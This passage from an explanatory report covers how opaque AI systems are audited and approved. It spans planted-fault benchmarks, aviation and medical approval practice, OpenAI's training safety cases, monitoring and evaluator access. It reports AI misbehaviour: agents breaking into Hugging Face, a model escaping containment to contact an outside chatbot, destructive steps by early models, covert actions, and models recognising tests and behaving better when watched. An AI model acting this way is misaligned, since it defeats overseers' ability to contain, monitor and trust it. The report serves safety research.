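For Llama, the usual test found a difference of less than one percentage point, while steering indicated a much stronger dependence, which the test using names confirmed. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, the usual test found a bias in the opposite direction from the other two. The sizes of these effects aren't exactly comparable, because steering gives a slope and the other tests give a difference between groups. With names that both sexes use fairly often, the measured bias shrank to less than a point in every model, so an auditor who picked such names would have missed it too.

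This is good evidence that a white-box test can expose a gap in a set of input-output tests. Better-chosen inputs also revealed the bias, so it could be detected without white-box access. An auditor with that access could use steering to decide which input-output tests to write, then report results that a bank or a court can check without access to the weights.

The evidence is less clear on another task, in which models judged defendants from a sample of their speech. For a legal model called Saul, steering towards the concept of a Black speaker raised the conviction rate by about 20 points with one vector but only 5 with another, while stating the defendant's race lowered it by about 15. Cyberey and colleagues ran their name-based check only on the loan applications, so there is no comparable check to show which result to believe for Saul.

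### How planting a fault changes the model

Training a narrow fault into a model can damage the model or leave traces that a naturally occurring fault would not. Either effect can change how well an auditing method appears to work.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanations, using the same rules but a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The original models had kept 85.7% of their base model's score for conversation but only 46.7% for natural-looking reasoning, and some could no longer say anything but "yes" or "no". Both scores were significantly better in the retrained models, and the logit lens improved most where general ability had recovered most. The logit lens's poor result in Pando may therefore be partly due to the original models' loss of general ability.

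Wang and colleagues then built their own models with biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of them. White-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding a bias towards aggressive treatment for young patients. Models closer to the original in medical accuracy revealed more about the racial bias, and those closer to the original in conversation revealed less about a gender bias. So no one method consistently had the advantage on more realistic models. These are all correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that realism caused the differences.

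Part of the damage is avoidable. Wang and colleagues recommend blending the altered model's weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

In one model with the age bias, a blend with $q = 0.8$ gave the biased answer about as often as the fully altered model, while its other abilities moved back towards those of the original model. When $q$ was below about 0.6, the bias was too weak to use.

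AuditBench had a problem of this kind before publication. A mistake in the training data made some models write an imaginary user's reply after their own. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The mistake was unrelated to the planted behaviours, but it could have given auditors a false clue.

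### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on odd behaviour that had arisen by itself. For example, Google's model Gemma 3 27B misread a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, and answered that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 9, when the code returns a number from 2 to 11. The misleading parameter names had caused most of the mistakes, because when an investigating agent renamed them `a` and `b`, the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to one of 30.

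The researchers built a prediction test from thousands of such investigations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the chance that the change would alter the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also use an activation oracle (a model that describes activations in words) or an SAE. Neither tool improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, so a weak predictor is unlikely to be the explanation.

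The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among the claims where the change did alter the behaviour, the output of the model that describes activations included the causal link in only 0.6%. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why similar tools had done well on planted faults. If a model trained to keep a word secret has that word active in a conversation that never mentions it, an auditor only has to notice that the word is out of place. When the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, an auditor would expect to find it in the activations anyway.

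This experiment doesn't settle how well the tools would detect a hidden aim. Such an aim might resemble the secret word more than the parameter names, because the prompt need not mention it. The experiment also excluded steering, the method that revealed the influence of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because steering would have come too close to running the test that the model was supposed to predict. And it covered only behaviour whose cause someone can find by editing the prompt, for about $1–2 an investigation. An overseer would rather edit the prompt than read activations, and would need a white-box method mainly where no such edit is available.

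The tested models are another reason for caution, because all are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. They range from 2 billion parameters in Pando to 70 billion in AuditBench. A larger model might represent its aims more clearly or conceal them better. Unlike these models, a capable scheming model would have faults that nobody planted, and it might know more about auditing.

### What a test of staged review would need

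None of these experiments includes staged review, in which reviewers judge a piece of work rather than a model, as the auditors do. MONA's experiments are relevant to approving steps, but they measured what a model learned from approval, not how many faults reviewers caught.

A fair comparison would have to measure the harm that each method fails to prevent. In the hospital's migration, researchers could plant faults in the agents, including some that spoil the allergy mapping and some that never affect the records. One group of overseers would review the agents' work at each gate. Another would spend the same number of hours questioning the agents and reading their activations before the work began, and a third would divide its time between the two methods. For each group, the researchers would then count the wrong charts that reached a ward, the sound work rejected and the hours spent.

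The groups might well catch different faults. An agent secretly loyal to Russia's interests could produce a perfect mapping, and the reviewers at the gates would be right to pass it. An audit that found the loyalty would help anyone planning to use the same agent for policy advice, but it would not improve the migration. The blank allergy field, however, can occur without any agent having a hidden aim. An auditor could investigate every model thoroughly, correctly report that none was hiding anything, and still miss the error before it reached the pharmacist.

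## How do aviation, medicine and AI developers approve systems they cannot explain?

Regulators and companies already have to approve or reject opaque systems, so they can't wait for an experiment like that one. Aviation has gone furthest in setting out what evidence a developer must provide at each stage.

### Learning assurance in aviation

On a large airliner, a failure that could cause a crash must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this with tests alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years. Aviation authorities therefore also ask how a company built the system. For ordinary software, the process is V-shaped. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for smaller and smaller parts, write the code, and then test each level against its own requirements, from the smallest parts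 back up to the whole aircraft.

This works for code because an engineer can trace each line to the requirement it serves, which nobody can do for a neural network's weights. Aviation Today (2021) describes a related problem raised in a 2021 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing a camera system to spot other aircraft. The result of training depends on the whole process, including the data and the hardware, and is much less predictable than the result of compiling code into a program.

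EASA's response is learning assurance, which adds stages for data and training in the middle of the V, turning it into a W. The stages below come from the diagram in *CoDANN II* (2021), a report EASA wrote with Daedalean. The details in the last column are invented.

| Stage | Evidence due | For a camera that spots other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the component must do, in which conditions, and how often it may fail | It must find a small plane 2 km away, by day and outside cloud |
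| Data management | How the developer collected, selected and labelled the data, and whether they cover those conditions | Enough correctly labelled images of each kind of aircraft against sky, sea and hills |
| Learning process management | The type of network, the training settings and the pass mark, with reasons | The largest acceptable share of missed aircraft |
| Model training | A record that would let someone else repeat the run | The versions of the data and software, and the final weights |
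| Learning process verification | Performance on data kept out of training, and under small disturbances | Results from new flights, some with glare or a dirty lens |
| Model implementation | Whatever the developer changed to make the network run on aircraft hardware | Which weights the developer rounded to save memory |
| Inference model verification and integration | Tests of the converted network on that hardware, together with the rest of the system | The same detections as before, early enough to warn the pilot |
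| Independent data and learning verification | A separate check of the data and the training | A search for test images that slipped into the training data |
| Requirements verification | Tests of the component, then of the larger system, against the original requirements | Flights towards real aircraft |

These checks catch mistakes that a test of the trained network would miss. For example, rounding the weights makes the network that flies slightly different from the one that passed in the laboratory, and can push a plane's score from just above the detection threshold to just below it. The checks don't explain why the network takes a particular patch of pixels for a plane.

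The data stage depends on the conditions being few enough to cover. If the developer distinguishes four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, four bands of altitude, six types of aircraft and five backgrounds, there are 2,400 combinations. With 300 separate encounters of each and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate in every combination is about 1%. This requires 720,000 encounters, which is feasible, at least with simulated flights, but 1% is far above one in a billion. The aircraft still needs other protection, such as transponders and a pilot who looks out of the window, and those have to fail for different reasons than the camera does.

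EASA asks for less evidence about a tool if someone checks its work. According to a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, an AI tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on the outputs without such a check, the developer must qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk. EASA thus decides how much paperwork to require using a distinction close to Carlsmith's between judging the work and judging its producer. EASA also warns that a human "in the loop" isn't enough by itself. It wants evidence that the person has the training, the alerts and a realistic chance to override the system.

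Most of these expectations are still guidance. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. EASA proposed a third issue on 3 June 2026. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it links to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* mentions a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would write the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In its September paper, EASA still described the work as a basis for future rulemaking.

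### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain how lithium steadies patients' moods. Trials had shown that the drugs helped. Other treatments with a convincing explanation have sometimes turned out to be useless or harmful because the theory behind them was wrong. London concludes that demanding explanations can hurt patients if it makes hospitals choose a less accurate system, and that regulators should instead insist on careful validation for a specific use.

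Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, took the opposite side the same year in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She disputes that hospitals or courts have to give up accuracy to use models they can understand. When the data consist of meaningful fields, such as age or blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as opaque ones. Her best-known example is a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as the proprietary program COMPAS.

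Rudin also rejects the common compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. The simpler model can't match the original in every case, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are. Rudin calls a model "interpretable" only if people can follow its own rules. This is stricter than requiring researchers to apply interpretability methods to a finished network.

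In a case from the 1990s that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a readable set of rules learned from the same data included the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave asthmatic patients more intensive care and more of them survived. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them.

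Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, since asthmatic patients there did die less often. This is a serious problem for relying on validated accuracy if the validation covers only the prediction. A trial that let the network decide who went home would have exposed the error, but patients might have died. London's argument therefore seems to hold when the validation tests the decision a hospital will make, as drug trials do. Where a readable model is about as accurate, Rudin's position is persuasive, because reading the rule was much easier and safer than running a trial would have been. But nobody has a readable model that can write software or hold a conversation as well as a large language model, so for those tasks her advice amounts to not using AI at all.

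The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approach is mostly consistent with London's view. The agency doesn't require an AI device to be interpretable. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and the agency expects test data that are independent of the training data. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission, which is awkward for software that a maker could retrain every month. Since 2022, US law has allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the changes, provides a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

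A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 92% of tumours in an independent set of images and do no worse than the old one for either sex. The company can release the new version under the plan, without asking the agency again, only if it passes. The agency has approved the test in advance, without seeing the version that will be released. This is reasonable for a narrow change with a measurable result, and a change to the intended use generally falls outside the plan.

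### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In aviation and medicine, approval comes before the public uses a product. AI developers also have to consider risks during training, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so in an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop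 as well as to deploy. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the measures:

- For alignment, people and AI agents look for training tasks that reward cheating. The developer tracks how often the model recognises tests, with limits that block the run. Automatic graders don't see the chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.
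- For containment, the developer uses models from the run itself to attack the closed environment and every service the model could reach, then fixes the gaps. It stores the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.
- For monitoring, a live system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, even at the cost of false alarms, and alert someone on call.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a run stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Another member of staff writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Discovering a new flaw that could invalidate the case triggers a plan for pausing every run that depends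 on the case.

A case for a training run has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, since training will change the current one. Evidence of good behaviour at the start may not apply a month later. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI therefore relies more on containment and monitoring during training, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access.

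Some of this is already in use at OpenAI. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a system that requires an approved safety justification for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and can stop a job within 35 seconds. If the system fails, the models stay blocked until it recovers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring also covers the model's internals. Classifiers read its activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

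In September a monitor caught a model that had found a gap in its containment and contacted an outside chatbot, so monitoring has made up for a containment failure at least once. But a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee then spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR (2026). A safety case that relies on monitoring to work when other protections fail would have to include how often such attacks succeed.

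In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that listing risks and answering each one may leave some out. He would also count a prevented attempt at misconduct as an incident, a view that the HACKTRACE experiments with cheating detectors support.

On 1 December OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want the requirements for the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. To measure capability, they favour perplexity combined with other tests. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th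 token of a text with $N$ tokens, its perplexity is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big)$$

A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance scores 4, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI computed its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

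### What one system card rests on

Developers already publish a looser kind of argument in their system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, combines different kinds of evidence, and it takes different access to check each of them:

| Conclusion | What it rests on | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions sometimes took destructive steps to finish a task | Behaviour: records of what those versions did | The early versions, or complete logs |
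| Ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation | Internals: features for rule-breaking were often active at those moments | The weights and Anthropic's dictionary of features |
| Training did not directly teach the model to evade the feature alarms | Process: Anthropic never rewarded or penalised the activations | The training code and records |

A customer can't check any of these by questioning the released model. The last is the hardest for an outsider to test by experiment, because a model trained against the alarms might look just like a well-behaved one.

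### What auditors may see

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send queries may never find the input that causes a failure, can't easily test parts of the system separately, and learns little about how to fix problems. With access to the weights, the auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or retrain the model briefly to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Documents and training data show the auditor where to look for problems. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

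The best tools in AuditBench didn't read activations, but the benchmark didn't test letting auditors retrain the model or see documents. Its results therefore weaken the case for particular interpretability tools more than the case for giving auditors access.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means.

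In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and internal tools. METR can publish without approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can still redact customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and has no regulator behind it.

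OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects their terms:

| Assessor | Developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
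| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; results on internal models stay private |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is unusually well suited to a safety case because it divides the question into four claims that need different evidence. Training records are needed to show that training didn't reward subversion. Apollo will use tests to check that models don't attempt subversion under pressure, and logs to check that they haven't attempted it in internal use. It will also assess whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

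None of the four assessors can use the Slack workspace where OpenAI employees talk to one another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, which "help[s] you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen their access over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes are in the published terms. Zvi considers the assessments worthwhile and notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI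 follows its own safety commitments.

Two METR reviews show what outsiders can add. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. Finding this problem mainly required reading the report critically. For a review published in November, METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and compared the public and private versions of a later risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" in Anthropic's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could not have discovered this by querying the model. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates, and Sam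 McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

### Where the comparison with other industries fails

Aviation's process starts from a narrow specification. The aircraft detector has one job and 2,400 combinations of conditions. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of conditions. Even if thirty yes-or-no features were enough to describe its uses, they would give more than a billion combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take over 300 billion tests. Developers therefore can't specify what the data must cover in the early stages of the W, which leaves them nothing definite to check against in the later stages. A company can avoid this problem by approving a narrow use, such as a model that only proposes a field-by-field mapping for a hospital, but that doesn't help a developer decide whether to continue training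 the model itself.

Aviation and medicine also differ from AI development in who can refuse approval. EASA and the FDA can keep a product off the market even if its maker objects. The people with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines work for OpenAI, and its rivals may continue if it pauses.

A bigger difference is that a language model, unlike an aircraft component, can behave better when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this too. In 2015, US regulators announced that the cars' software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner setting, while on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the gap by measuring emissions in ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers had written that behaviour into the software, so investigators could look for the code responsible. A language model can learn such behaviour in training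 without anyone programming it, so there is no equivalent code to find.

Drug trials partly correct for people's responses to being tested by not telling patients whether they received the drug or a placebo. The equivalent for an AI model would be to hide whether it is being tested at all, but newer models are getting better at detecting tests.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. For the aircraft detector, a thirtyfold fall in misses on representative images would be strong evidence of a similar fall in flight. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that better recognition of tests may have affected the results. If o3 had only learned to recognise 97% of the tests and behave well in those, its rate would also have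 dropped to about 0.4% ($0.13 \times 0.03$), with no change in real use. Recognition probably explains much less of the improvement than that, but the test score alone can't show how much.
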